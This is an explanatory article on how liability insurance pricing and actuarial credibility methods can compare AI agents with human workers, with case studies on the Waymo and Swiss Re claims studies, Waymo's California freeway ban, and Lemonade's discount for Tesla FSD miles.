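# Insurance pricing as a standard for comparing AI agents with human workers

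## How an insurance price can act as a safety standard

Liability insurance covers what a policyholder owes for harming others. A driver's policy pays the injured pedestrian, and an accountant's pays the client whose tax return was wrong. The policyholder pays a premium, which the insurer sets in advance from an estimate of how often claims will come and how much each will cost. For most kinds of work, insurers base that estimate on decades of claims against people.

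AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions with little or no human supervision of each step, now do some of the same work. The business that uses an agent (its deployer, as distinct from the company that built the model) can still owe damages when the work goes wrong, so it still wants insurance. The underwriter, who decides whether to insure a risk and at what price, must estimate how often the agent will cause a loss. Often the closest comparison is the claims record of the people who did the job before. Cheap cover gives deployers one more reason to switch to agents, but if nobody will sell cover, some deployers cannot switch, even where no statute mentions AI.

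The general idea is older than AI agents. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do, because they hold better information about risk. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute they added a second reason, competition: an insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can undercut its rivals. Others doubt that this happens often. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects the evidence on both sides, including insurers that wrote safety codes and paid for research, and insurers that underpriced risk to win market share or taught policyholders to tick boxes. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents.)

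### Who buys cover, and why

Some people buy liability insurance because the law requires it. Most American states, for example, require it of drivers. Others buy it because hardly anyone will deal with them without it. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) notes that lawyers, doctors and engineers can hardly practise without professional liability insurance, which covers faulty professional work and is called malpractice insurance in medicine. Corporate clients commonly require a minimum amount of cover in their contracts with consultants and software suppliers. Lenders set similar requirements, and according to *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013), car finance contracts made insurance compulsory in practice for much of the American public well before statutes did.

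The argument for compulsory liability insurance starts with people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* gives the example of a person with $20,000 in assets who faces a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. Full cover, sold at cost, would take $10,000 of his money, and he may well go without it because four fifths of that would go towards damages he could never have paid anyway. He also has too little reason to be careful, since the most he can lose is $20,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, and a large company can be judgment-proof too if the harm is big enough.

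Where people buy insurance, insurers pay most of the damages. According to Shavell, they paid about $61 billion of the $65 billion in American tort payments in 1990.

### How an insurer builds a premium

Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuarial candidates, begin with the oddity of the product. A soup company knows what a can costs before selling it. An insurer finds out afterwards, sometimes years afterwards. The premium therefore has to cover the claims the insurer expects, the cost of handling them, the cost of running the business, and a profit. Put shortly:

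premium = (claim frequency × average claim cost) + loading

The product in brackets is the expected loss. In an example from Mahler and Dean's *Credibility* (2001), 200 cars produce $80,000 of claims in a year, so the observed loss is $400 per car. The loading is the rest of the price, which covers expenses, profit, a margin for uncertainty, and a return on the capital that the insurer holds against bad years.

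Insurers measure frequency per exposure unit, the quantity of activity on which they charge. For a house, the unit is one house insured for one year. For injuries to workers in the United States, it is usually a hundred dollars of payroll. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001), a good unit tracks the potential for loss, responds when that potential changes, and is something an insurer can count. These aims conflict. For example, the best unit for product liability might be the number of products now in use, but usually nobody can determine that number.

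Some of the units insurers use to price the risks of human work are less suitable for AI agents. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, a 2026 article by the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, says that insurers still price standard policies for technology companies by revenue, headcount, sector and past claims. Suppose a firm replaces twenty clerks with one agent. Any part of the premium that depends on headcount falls, while the volume of work and the opportunities for error stay the same or grow. Charging per task avoids this problem, provided the insurer can get a reliable count of tasks.

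In an invented example, an accounting firm prepares payroll tax returns for small businesses, first with human staff and then with an AI agent. The exposure unit is 1,000 returns.

| Per 1,000 returns (invented figures) | Human staff | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2 | 1 |
| Average claim cost | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Loading for expenses and ordinary profit | $4,000 | $4,000 |
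| Extra loading for uncertainty and capital | $0 | $4,000 |
| Premium | $14,000 | $16,000 |

The agent draws half as many claims as the staff, but each one costs more, perhaps because the agent repeats a mistake for several months before anyone notices. Its expected loss is still a fifth lower, yet its premium is a seventh higher because of the extra loading the insurer adds. The insurer adds it because it is unsure of its estimate and must hold more capital in case copies of one model all fail together.

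A higher premium does not necessarily mean a more dangerous worker. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by Insurance Thought Leadership, wrote in June 2026 that insurers "end up pricing uncertainty rather than risk" when a model cannot be tested. To judge safety from a premium, a reader would need to see the expected loss and the loading added to it as separate figures, which insurers do not normally print on the policy.

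### How much a short record counts

The table takes the agent's rate of one claim per 1,000 returns as known. A real insurer would have a short record and would wonder how much of it was luck. Actuaries deal with this through credibility, the weight they give to a risk's own claims record as against the average of some wider group. The formula is a weighted average:

estimate = Z × (own record) + (1 − Z) × (other information)

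Z, the weight given to a record, ranges from 0 to 1. In the classical version of the method, Z reaches 1 once the record contains about 1,082 claims.

Mahler and Dean show how that number is derived. If an insurer expects n claims and they arrive independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √n. The actuary wants a 90% chance that the observed count falls within 5% of the expected one. On a normal curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. Setting 0.05 × n equal to 1.645 × √n gives √n = 32.9, so n = 1,082.

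Below that number, the weight is the square root of the fraction achieved:

Z = √(claims ÷ 1,082)

The OpenActTexts textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains why the credibility factor Z is a square root. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of claims behind it, so its random swings shrink with the square root of that number. Multiplying a thin record by Z scales its swings down to the size a full record would have.

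Now return to the agent. Say it has prepared 40,000 returns and drawn 40 claims. Then Z = √(40 ÷ 1,082), or about 0.19. If the underwriter uses the human staff's rate of 2 claims per 1,000 as the other information, the estimate for the agent is 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 2, roughly 1.8 claims per 1,000. After 40,000 returns at half the human rate, the agent gets credit for being about a tenth better. At $8,000 a claim the expected loss is now some $14,500, and with the same loading the premium comes to about $22,500. (An underwriter might trim the margin for uncertainty at this point, since the weighting has already done part of that job.)

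The agent's own record carries full weight after 1,082 claims, which would take about 1.08 million returns at one claim per 1,000. An agent no better than the human staff would need half as many returns. Somewhat perversely, a safer agent must therefore do more work before it reaches that threshold. The count may also restart with a new version of the model, if the insurer decides to treat it as a different worker.

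Two choices in this calculation matter more than they appear to. The first is the target of 5% and 90%, which Mahler and Dean admit is a matter of judgment. If an insurer accepted being within 10% instead of 5%, it would give full weight at 271 claims, and the agent's 40 claims would count for 38% instead of 19%. The second is what to use as the "other information". The actuary can choose the human benchmark, the group of people with whom the insurer compares the agent, but the theory doesn't require it. With that choice, the agent is initially priced as though it drew claims as often as a person, and its price falls only if its own claims record is better.

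The figure of 1,082 claims also applies only to claim frequency. Estimating the average claim cost has a separate requirement, which is often larger because claim sizes vary so much. If the standard deviation of claim size is three times the average, the requirement is nine times 1,082, or nearly 10,000 claims. The derivation also assumes that claims are independent. When claims arrive in clusters, the variance of the claim count exceeds its mean, and the number of claims required is multiplied by the ratio of variance to mean. Copies of one agent might all make the same mistake in the same week, which human accountants do not usually do.

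### Two problems that push insurers towards setting standards

An insurer that only collected premiums and paid claims would face moral hazard, the tendency of customers to take less care once someone else bears the loss. People once thought this problem serious enough to condemn liability insurance altogether. Shavell cites a legal historian's remark that such insurance would have been "unthinkable" at the start of the nineteenth century, and notes that the Soviet Union banned it.

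His worked example shows that insurance can either weaken or preserve a firm's incentive to take precautions, depending on the policy. A $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 harm from 10% to 7%. This reduces expected harm by $3,000, so the precaution is worth taking. A fully insured firm that pays the same premium either way will not take it. But if the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution, it can charge $7,000 with it and $10,000 without, and the firm will spend the $1,000 to get the lower premium. If the insurer cannot see this, it can sell partial cover instead. With $60,000 of cover, the firm bears the other $40,000 itself, so the precaution saves the firm $1,200 in expected loss, which is still more than the precaution costs.

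Much therefore turns on what the insurer can observe. For an AI agent, care means things like which model the deployer uses, what the agent may do without asking, and who checks its work. There is some reason to think that underwriters see little of this at present. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite one survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is suggestive at most. (The lead author is the same Trout.)

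The second problem is adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. If every firm with an AI agent pays one flat price, firms that let their agents move money unsupervised get the best deal. Careful firms find the price too high and leave, and the average risk among those who stay rises. Baker and Swedloff point out that competition makes this problem worse. An insurer that sorts good risks from bad lowers its own claims, and may leave its rivals with the customers it turned away.

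An insurer has to decide what careful work looks like before it can sort customers by risk or get them to be more careful. Once it acts on that decision, it has something close to a safety standard.

### Price, conditions, exclusion and refusal

The insurer's gentlest method is to charge more for the riskier way of working and leave the choice to the policyholder, which is why Logue likens premiums to carbon taxes. This changes behaviour only when the extra premium exceeds what the firm gains from the riskier choice. In the invented case, the agent costs about $8.50 more per return to insure than the human staff once the insurer allows for its short record. If the agent saves $20 a return in wages, the deployer will pay the higher premium and keep using it.

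Price differences can also be too small to notice. Baker and Swedloff describe the insurance that American public companies buy against lawsuits by their shareholders. Insurers in that market try to price by risk, but the price differences are small compared with the sums at stake, and the insurers offer no discount for specific precautions. One industry veteran recalled sending detailed recommendations for avoiding claims to a customer, who sent them back and did not want them in the files.

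Insurers can go further by setting conditions of cover, so that the policy pays only if the deployer takes certain steps, such as having a qualified accountant review every return above a certain value. The insurer can enforce this without constant monitoring, by investigating after a loss and refusing the claim if nobody did the review. Shavell shows that in principle this gives the policyholder the right incentive. A condition is therefore effective when losing the payout would matter to the deployer and the insurer can establish what happened.

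Insurers impose detailed safety instructions less often than one might expect, which Logue attributes partly to tort law. In most American states, an insurer that carries out a safety inspection carelessly can be liable to the people who get hurt.

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. The deployer may still use its agent but must bear any excluded losses itself. That strongly deters a firm with a lot to lose, or one whose clients insist on cover that includes AI work. It does little to deter a firm with few assets, and that firm's injured clients may go unpaid. Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI, but until recently most deployers faced none. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the AI agent risk that insurers carry is in silent cover, meaning older policies that may pay for AI losses because they don't mention AI. Nobody priced that risk,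 so it gave deployers no incentive either way.

Refusal is the bluntest of the four. When the law or a professional body requires insurance for the work, an insurer can prevent the work by declining to sell the cover, which is why Logue calls insurers gatekeepers. But the work can still go ahead if even one other insurer accepts the business, whether because it has better information or because it wants to grow.

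### Firms that can do without an insurer

All four methods depend on the deployer wanting or needing a policy from an outside insurer. A judgment-proof firm does not want one, for the reason in the $20,000 example, so no underwriter examines what it does unless the law or a client requires it to buy insurance. A very rich firm may not need one, because it can pay claims out of its own funds or set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Courts can still hold such a firm liable, which gives it a financial reason to be careful, but no outside underwriter can raise its price or refuse to cover it.

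The usual remedy is to make insurance compulsory. Trout would apply such a rule to the leading AI developers and also bar them from using pure captives. But Shavell shows that if insurers cannot observe how much care firms take, forcing firms to buy full cover leaves them with no reason to take care. In his model, a mandate improves safety when insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones and charge accordingly. Whether insurers can do this for AI agents remains an open question.

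### Claims paid and harm done

Even a perfectly accurate premium predicts only what the insurer will pay. Werner and Modlin define a loss as the compensation payable to a claimant "under the terms of the insurance policy". Harm that the policy excludes, or for which the law gives no remedy, is not a loss in this sense. They also list changes in the law as a reason to adjust old claims data before using it to set new prices. A court ruling can raise the price of insuring a worker even if the worker's mistakes stay the same.

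Much harm never becomes a claim. Victims may not know who caused it, or may find that suing costs more than it would bring in. As Shavell puts it, if the harm is h and the injurer pays for it only with probability p, the expected payment is ph, which is less than h. Liability for negligence covers even less of the harm, since a careful injurer owes nothing for the harm it does.

Claims can be a misleading way to compare a person with an AI agent because p may differ between them. In the payroll example, the human staff and the agent might each make four harmful errors per 1,000 returns. If clients trace half of the human errors to the firm and claim for them, there are two claims. If they trace only a quarter of the agent's errors, perhaps because its mistakes look like ordinary tax notices, there is one. The claims column would be the same as in the table above, with the agent at half the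 human rate, even though the agent was no safer.

An insurance premium can also overstate the harm an AI agent does relative to a human worker. People may sue more readily over a machine's mistake than over a person's, or a court may hold the deployer of an agent to a stricter rule than it applies to an employee. In driving, where Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared driverless cars with human drivers on insurance claims, crashes are hard to miss, so the gap between claims and harm is probably modest. In medicine or professional advice, a client can suffer for years from an error without learning of it, so a low premium is much weaker evidence of safe work.

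## Waymo and Swiss Re: driverless cars against human drivers

Driving is probably the easiest job in which to compare AI agents with people by their insurance claims, because insurers have covered motorists for generations and people usually seek compensation when their cars are damaged. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began working on the comparison in 2022 with Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers).

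Waymo and Swiss Re count liability claims. If a motorist runs into a Waymo waiting at a light, the claim normally goes to the motorist's insurer, so it doesn't enter Waymo's record. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) therefore uses claims as "a proxy for at-fault collisions". Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that it was "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay claims for reasons other than fault. They may settle a small, doubtful claim because fighting it would cost more.

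### The first 3.8 million miles

The first study covered San Francisco and Phoenix. Swiss Re built the human benchmark from more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles of private driving. Waymo reported 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims, compared with a human rate of 1.11. Waymo had three property damage claims in total. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about twelve, along with about four injury claims.

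Waymo announced that its cars had "completely eliminated" injury claims, but 3.8 million miles was too short a record to support that. A driver with average human risk would have about a 1.5% chance of driving that far without an injury claim. The 95% interval around a count of zero extends to 0.97 claims per million miles, not far below the human rate of 1.11. The larger study that followed included two injury claims.

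### How the larger study built its human benchmark

The second study covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage, and Swiss Re supplied the data on human drivers, this time from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

Insurers of private cars measure exposure in car-years, one car insured for one year, while Waymo measures it in miles. To get a human rate per mile, an analyst multiplies the car-years by an estimate of how far such cars travel in a year. In an invented example, if owners in one zip code insure 10,000 cars for a year, drive each one 11,000 miles and face 330 property damage claims, they drive 110 million miles and have 3 claims per million miles. If they really drove 10% less, the rate would be 3.3. Such an error changes the human rate slightly, but the mileage estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly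 nine to explain Waymo's result.

Claim rates also vary between neighbourhoods, so Swiss Re calibrated the benchmark by zip code. The human rate for central San Francisco therefore comes from people insured there rather than from a national average. The match is inexact because insurers record a private car at its owner's home address, and the owner may crash elsewhere. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, lists this link between home address and driving location among the assumptions of ordinary car insurance that do not fully hold for driverless fleets.

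Both of Waymo's injury claims were still open when the study appeared. The study counted them, which is the cautious choice because an open claim can close without payment. If both did, Waymo's count would fall to zero. But injured people sometimes claim long after a crash, and an early count misses those claims.

The results for 25.3 million miles look like this. The rates and intervals follow from the counts.

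| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's claims | 9 | 2 |
| Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.68) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.29) |
| Claims expected of average drivers (rate) | 78 (3.08) | 26 (1.03) |
| Claims expected of drivers of recent cars (rate) | 63 (2.49) | 21 (0.83) |
| Reduction against average drivers (95% interval) | 88% (78% to 95%) | 92% (72% to 99%) |
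| Reduction against recent cars (95% interval) | 86% (73% to 93%) | 90% (66% to 99%) |

### How much nine claims can show

The intervals are wide because there are so few claims. The calculation again assumes that claims arrive independently and follow a Poisson distribution. For the nine property damage claims, the upper limit is 17.1, the true average at which nine or fewer claims would have a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is 4.1, the average at which nine or more would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing these limits by 25.3 million miles gives 0.68 and 0.16 claims per million miles. For the two injury claims, the same method gives limits of 0.24 and 7.2 claims, so the upper limit is about thirty times the lower.

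The intervals for the reductions leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark. This makes little difference, since almost all of the random uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller record. In an example on Waymo's safety page that uses crash data, adding human miles barely narrows the interval once the benchmark covers more than about 100 million miles.

If Waymo's cars drew property damage claims at the human rate, the chance of nine or fewer claims would be less than one in a billion billion. Luck therefore can't explain the low count, and any serious doubt has to be about bias in the comparison.

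The study could be biased, since Waymo employees helped write it, Waymo provided half of the data, and Swiss Re was Waymo's business partner. But if Waymo's cars had really performed like human drivers, Waymo would have had to lose track of about 69 property damage claims to get this result, each from an outside claimant seeking payment. Smaller choices, such as how to treat a claim that Waymo disputes, could move the 88% figure by some points but could hardly reverse the result.

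### The same record at an insurer's desk

Chris Moore, president of the Lloyd's syndicate Apollo ibott, called the result "a staggering benchmark". An underwriter who applied the classical credibility rule would nevertheless have changed Waymo's expected claim frequency very little. The rule gives a record full weight at 1,082 claims, and Waymo had nine for property damage:

Z = √(9 ÷ 1,082) = 0.091

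estimate = 0.091 × 0.36 + 0.909 × 3.08 = 2.83 claims per million miles

That is 8% below the human rate, from a record that is 88% below it.

Both figures are right for their purposes. The 88% describes what happened over 25.3 million miles, while the 8% comes from a rule for keeping prices steady. Nine claims have a standard deviation of three, so a repeat of the same driving could easily produce six or twelve. An insurer that priced on the record alone might therefore raise or lower its price by a third because of chance.

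As a forecast, though, 2.83 is poor. It implies about 72 property damage claims over the next 25.3 million miles, and hardly anyone who had just seen nine would expect 72. The rule accounts only for how noisy the record is in percentage terms. Luck could make Waymo's count six or twelve, but both are far below 78, and the formula has no term for that distance.

The answer would change if the underwriter weighted the record by the number of claims expected instead of the number observed. Mahler and Dean derive the standard of 1,082 from the expected count. For Waymo, that count is 78 if the underwriter starts from the human benchmark, which raises Z to 0.27. The underwriter could also accept a looser standard, or blend Waymo's record with the rate for recent cars.

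A bigger change comes from the Bühlmann method, which Jang uses as a starting point. Its weight is

Z = miles ÷ (miles + K)

where K is the random variation within one driver's (or fleet's) record divided by the variation in true risk between drivers. If true risks differ a lot, K is small and a fleet's own record soon dominates. With Poisson claims, K equals 1 ÷ (c² × m). Here m is the starting rate, 3.08 per million miles, and c is the underwriter's uncertainty about the fleet's true rate, written as a fraction of m. An underwriter who would not be surprised by a rate half as high or half as high again might set c at 0.5. K is then 1.3 million miles, Z is 0.95, and the estimate falls to 0.49. An underwriter who feels sure that any driver, human or machine, will land close to the human average might set c at 0.1. K is then 32.5 million miles and Z only 0.44.

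| Method for Waymo's property damage claims | Estimate per million miles | Below the human rate by |
|---|---|---|
| Classical rule, 9 observed claims | 2.83 | 8% |
| Same, but accepting a 10% error instead of 5% | 2.58 | 16% |
| Classical rule, 78 expected claims | 2.35 | 24% |
| Classical rule, 9 observed claims, blended with recent cars | 2.30 | 25% |
| Bühlmann, c = 0.1 | 1.89 | 39% |
| Bühlmann, c = 0.5 | 0.49 | 84% |
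| Waymo's record alone | 0.36 | 88% |

The same claims record can therefore support expected frequencies that differ by a factor of eight, with no errors in the arithmetic. The fifth row is the hardest to defend, because someone who started out that certain has now seen an eighth of the claims they expected and should doubt their starting belief. A forecast between 0.4 and 0.5 seems the most sensible for the same cars on the same streets. An insurer that charged for 2.83 would eventually lose the business to a rival that priced on that forecast, provided the rival had the capital and was willing to take the risk.

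### New cities and new software

The forecast is for the same cars on the same streets, but Waymo keeps changing both. Jang points out that an insurer asked to cover Waymo in Miami needs a rate before Waymo has any record there. The insurer could blend in the human benchmark for Miami or Waymo's record elsewhere, and the latter is probably more informative.

Jang tested this kind of pooling on 648 Waymo crashes from federal reports, not insurance claims, covering about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The model gave each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46. The remaining weight went to the average of Waymo's cities, not to human drivers, so these weights can't be compared directly with the similarly low classical ones. A low weight here means only that Waymo's crash rate in one city is a good guide to its rate in another, so an insurer can rely mostly on the average.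 Pooling predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone. Jang also built a more elaborate version that learns which cities are similar from their roads and street life, and estimates that its advantage would become detectable at about twelve cities.

Software is the harder problem because each Waymo release may change the risk overnight. The population of human drivers changes slowly, so an insurer can use last year's claims to price next year's policies. Jang's remedy is to give every software version its own term in the model, but the model must then estimate each term from a fraction of the crashes. Waymo mostly pools all releases in its own comparisons because dividing the miles by version makes the estimates less precise. The 0.36 is therefore an average over several versions of the driver, and the next version could be better or worse.

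The study also doesn't give a price, which depends on the average cost of a claim as well as the number of claims. Two open injury claims are too few to provide a useful estimate of that cost. A bodily injury claim may be for a sore neck or for a lifetime of care, and each counts as one claim. There is some reason to expect claims against Waymo to cost more than claims against a private driver, since a private driver's policy limit often caps what a victim can recover in practice, and Alphabet has much more money than that. Claim counts can't show whether this has happened.

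### Which human drivers?

The average-driver benchmark covers everyone Swiss Re had data on, including careful drivers, drunk drivers and teenagers in old pickups. It is an estimate of what Waymo's miles would have cost in claims if ordinary private motorists had driven them.

Swiss Re's second benchmark includes only people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which brake automatically or warn the driver when the car drifts out of its lane. It addresses the fair objection that Waymo's cars are new, so some of its advantage over the first benchmark may come from the cars rather than the driving. The human rate for property damage falls by about a fifth, from 3.08 to 2.49, and Waymo's advantage shrinks by only two percentage points. Safety features may not explain all of the drop in the human rate, because people who own recent cars probably differ from other motorists in age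 and income.

Neither benchmark is made up of taxi drivers, the people Waymo replaces. Professional drivers might be better than average because of practice, or worse because of fatigue and hurried pick-ups. Waymo says that no public data give crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash types. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes one narrower estimate, from research by two universities' transport institutes on leased ride-hailing cars in San Francisco. One institute followed 1,149 cars for over five million miles, and the other followed 89 cars for about half a million. Their combined data showed one crash per 15,414 miles. Cruise, a rival driverless car company, published a comparison of its first million miles with human ride-hailing in the city.

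A rate of one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million, cannot be compared directly with 3.08 property damage claims per million miles, because some crashes, such as a scrape in a car park, may never become claims. For a fair comparison, an insurer would need claims against ride-hailing drivers, ideally in the same zip codes, and the Swiss Re studies do not include them.

Some would prefer a stricter benchmark than the average driver. In its research on collision avoidance, Waymo has tested its cars against a model of a driver who is sober and watching the hazard, and British law refers to a "careful and competent" driver. It is hard to build a claims benchmark for such a person because insurers do not record how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The human benchmark in claims data is therefore always some group of real drivers, with their faults included. That is fine for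 setting a premium, but "better than average" is a less demanding safety standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who are driving illegally, such as drunk drivers.

Road type also affects the comparison. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after the study, so its 25.3 million miles were essentially all on surface streets. Private motorists also use freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and insurance files do not separate the two. Including freeway driving probably lowers the human claim rate and so understates Waymo's advantage on city streets. The study also does not measure Waymo's safety on freeways.

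### Ten times the miles, but no new claims study

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than ten times the 25.3 million miles in the larger claims study. Waymo's safety page lists the newer mileage but still cites that study for insurance claims, because all later results have covered crashes.

In its own crash comparison through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the reduction is 95%. The human benchmarks come from police reports and exclude freeways. Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people don't report to the police, but this adjustment relies on national estimates and may not suit every city.

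The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers. According to TechSpot, it used federal crash data from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. This partly addresses the concern about Waymo's co-authorship. Waymo still files the federal reports on its own crashes, but regulators can investigate if the reports look wrong.

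The figures of 68%, 82% and 88% do not all measure the same thing, so they should not be read as a trend. The crash studies include collisions regardless of fault. About half of Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026 were front-to-rear collisions, in which one car runs into the back of another. Waymo had 88 of these where the benchmark predicts 169, a reduction of 48%. At intersections it had 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404. One likely reason for the difference is that a driverless car can avoid hitting others but can do little to stop others from hitting it. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* notes in its subtitle that people keep crashing into stationary Waymos. Many such crashes would produce a claim against the other driver, so Waymo should look better on claims than on crashes.

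Definitions of a crash also vary widely. Jang counts 648 crashes over 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million, about fifteen times Waymo's rate of property damage claims. Federal rules require driverless car companies to report even minor contact, and in 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

Even 271.3 million miles are too few to compare death rates with those of human drivers. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the 95% interval would still reach 1.4 per 100 million miles, and the American death rate is a little over one per 100 million. In fact, the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco in January 2025. Waymo counts deaths among serious injuries and does not report them separately, because it says it cannot yet show a significant difference. Insurers have the same difficulty,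 and it is more expensive for them because deaths and crippling injuries are rare but can account for a large part of what a liability policy eventually pays.

If Waymo's rate had held at 0.36 property damage claims per million miles, it would have had about 97 of these claims by June 2026. The classical rule would then give its record a weight of 0.30, which would put its estimated claim rate 26% below the human rate. Waymo would need to drive about three billion miles for its record to get full weight.

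### California's freeway ban

In May 2026 Waymo stopped its freeway rides. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in federal records in which Waymo cars drove into closed construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told the federal regulator that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". It recalled about 4,000 vehicles and worked on the software. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo resumed freeway rides on July 29, starting in Phoenix.

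On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept operating on surface streets.

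The department found that the cars' repeated entries into zones where people were working, which had continued despite earlier restrictions and fixes, were "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, as ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports. The incidents could have been hazardous without causing harm, and if Waymo is right, they add nothing to a count of injury or property damage claims. A construction worker who jumped clear of a taxi would have no loss that a liability insurer would normally pay for.

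A clean record after such incidents is weak evidence that they were harmless. If each entry into a work zone had a 1 in 50 chance of injuring somebody (an invented figure), there would still be a 72% chance that nobody had been hurt after 16 entries, 13 in the spring and three in November. An insurer looking only at claims would therefore most likely see none. If the fleet were ten times as large and made the same error at the same rate, the expected number of injuries would rise from about 0.3 to about three.

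Underwriters can consider more than claims. The construction-zone failures were in a federal recall filing by June, and anyone insuring the fleet could have read it and demanded a fix or declined to cover freeway miles. Doing so would have meant judging how the cars drive, as an engineer or a regulator does. The measured 88% reduction would not have helped with that, and might even have discouraged insurers from examining the driving at all.

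California imposed the ban because of a pattern of conduct that earlier fixes had failed to stop, and it did not use a human benchmark. The ban therefore does not show that Waymo's cars are worse than people on freeways. Human motorists also drive into closed lanes, sometimes hitting workers, and there seems to be no good count of how often this happens per million miles. To get its permit back, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, notes that the company plans to keep testing on freeways in the meantime with a trained specialist in the car.

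## Lemonade and Tesla: half price for miles the software drives

Waymo's cars have no human driver, but most cars with driving software still have a person at the wheel who turns the software on and off during a trip. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a car policy with separate prices for miles driven by the person and miles driven by the software. It covers Teslas that use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns while the driver watches the road. Lemonade charges about 50% less per mile when FSD is on. The human benchmark is the same owner driving the same car, rather than the general population of motorists that Swiss Re used for Waymo.

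*Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) explains that Lemonade reads the split between FSD and human-driven miles from the car through Tesla's Fleet API, a data link for outside companies, so it does not rely on owners to report their use of FSD. On an earnings call in February, Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, described separate prices for a parked car, a car driven by a human and a car driven by AI.

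Sales began in Arizona on January 26 and were due to start in Oregon a month later. Basenor's *Lemonade's 50% FSD Insurance Discount Reaches Tennessee*, a post on a vendor's blog, lists launches in Indiana and Colorado in June and in Tennessee in August. Lemonade (2026) added Missouri on September 2. At first a car needed Tesla's Hardware 4 onboard computer and firmware 2025.44.25.5 or newer. In October Lemonade (2026) extended the policy to older Hardware 3 cars running the FSD V14 Lite version of the software.

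### A month's bill

NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) describes Lemonade's pay-per-mile policies as charging a monthly base rate plus, typically, a few cents per mile. Suppose the base rate is $60, the mileage rate is 6 cents, and a driver covers 1,000 miles in a month, using FSD for 60% of them.

| Illustration (invented rates) | Miles | Rate per mile | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
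| Base rate | | | $60 |
| Human driving | 400 | 6 cents | $24 |
| FSD driving | 600 | 3 cents | $18 |
| Total | 1,000 | | $102 |

Without FSD the bill would be $120, so the driver saves $18, or 15%. Someone who used FSD for every mile would save 25%, because the half-price discount does not apply to the base rate. In some states Lemonade sets prices by driving behaviour instead of mileage, so the calculation may differ there.

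### What the 50% is evidence of

A 50% price cut could mean that Lemonade expects losses to fall by more or less than half, depending on the loading. Suppose 4 of the 6 cents pay for claims and the other 2 are loading. If the loading stays at 2 cents, a 3-cent price leaves 1 cent for claims, so Lemonade must expect losses to fall by 75%. If the loading also halves, losses must fall by 50%. If Lemonade gives up the loading to win customers, a 25% fall is enough for the price to cover claims.

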